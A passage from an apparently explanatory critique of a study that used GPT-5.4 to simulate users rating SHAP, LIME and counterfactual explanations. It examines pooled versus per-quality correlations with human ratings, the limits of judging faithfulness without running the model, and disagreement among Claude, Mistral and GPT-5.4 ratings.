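| Task adequacy | 0.214 | 0.653 |
| Faithfulness | 0.071 | 0.869 |
| Transparency | 0.037 | 0.814 |

(These are better as a rough guide than as exact shares. For transparency, the values for role, XAI method and type of model add up to more than 1.)

The instructions alone could produce this pattern, even though it seems reasonable for an explanation's perceived simplicity, but not its faithfulness, to depend on the reader. In the instructions, the "end user" had no technical background, just wanted a clear, simple explanation, and had to rate how intuitive the explanation was. The end user's simplicity ratings were 1.84 points lower than the developer's.

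### What the agreement with people means

To check GPT-5.4's ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked 48 people to rate explanations of a prediction about one telephone customer. Four were in text: a counterfactual and a set of SHAP scores for each of two models. The people and GPT-5.4 rated each text explanation on eight qualities, giving 32 pairs of average ratings. The rank correlation across the pairs was 0.693, which the paper describes as strong agreement.

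Pooling the qualities can produce a high correlation even if the people and the language model disagree about every explanation. Here is an invented example with two qualities:

| | Clarity: people | Clarity: model | Actionability: people | Actionability: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Explanation 2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Explanation 3 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
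| Explanation 4 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

People rate explanation 4 the clearest and most actionable, while the language model rates it the least clear and least actionable. The correlation between their ratings is −1 within each quality but 0.52 across all eight pairs, because both rate clarity higher than actionability. With eight qualities whose ratings didn't overlap, the same pattern would produce a pooled correlation of 0.97.

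In the real study, GPT-5.4 also rated some qualities much higher than others, with clarity averaging 5.70 and actionability 2.89 across all the text explanations. If people also find explanations more clear than actionable, part of the 0.693 reflects this shared view of explanations in general, which would not help in choosing between a counterfactual and SHAP.

The correlations within each quality are more relevant. They were 1.00 for perceived simplicity and transparency, 0.80 for faithfulness, 0.39 for clarity and −0.894 for actionability. With only four explanations, two unrelated rankings without ties would match perfectly one time in 24, so none of these figures means much alone. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call them exploratory. A better check would use many more explanations and calculate agreement separately for each quality.

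The researchers averaged GPT-5.4's ratings over all four roles before comparing them with people's, so they have no evidence that any single role, such as the simulated manager, rates explanations as its real counterparts do. A simulated role also lacks much of what makes a user different, including misunderstandings, deadlines and a personal stake in a decision such as a loan. For example, some of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed thought feature scores showed which way to change a value. A language model that understands feature scores won't make this mistake just because its instructions describe it as non-technical.

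About 95% of the text ratings concern artificial datasets in which most features are random numbers. This may be one reason for the low actionability ratings, since it is unclear what "the right next step" would be for an end user who learns that one of these numbers was important.

### Rating faithfulness without seeing the model

GPT-5.4 could not check whether an explanation was faithful, because it had the prediction, some of the input and the explanation but couldn't change the input and rerun the model being explained. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.127 between its faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME and a feature-removal score similar to AOPC. This result doesn't support the ratings, but it doesn't prove them wrong either, because feature-removal scores have their own faults.

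The ratings did correlate with three measures of stability, at 0.66 to 0.75. But stability is different from faithfulness, since a method can give the same wrong explanation every time. Pooling the methods may also explain the correlations again. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and got higher faithfulness ratings, which could produce a strong correlation even if the ratings were unrelated to stability within either method. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues mention this possibility.

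The instructions also named the XAI method and the type of model. GPT-5.4 may have rated SHAP highly because of text about SHAP in its training data, and logistic regression as transparent because textbooks describe it that way. Researchers could test this by labelling LIME's scores "SHAP" and checking whether the ratings rise. Kim and colleagues used a language model more safely in their study of the Crafter game, because they could check its predictions by running the game-playing model.

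Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using a language model to screen large numbers of explanations and then testing the important ones with users. For that to work, the results of the screening shouldn't depend much on which model does it. But when Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 rated the same 9,988 cases as GPT-5.4, the correlation for interpretability was 0.673 between GPT-5.4 and Claude, 0.183 between GPT-5.4 and Mistral, and −0.015 between Claude and Mistral. A team that screened for interpretability with Mistral could therefore test quite different explanations with its users than a team that used Claude.
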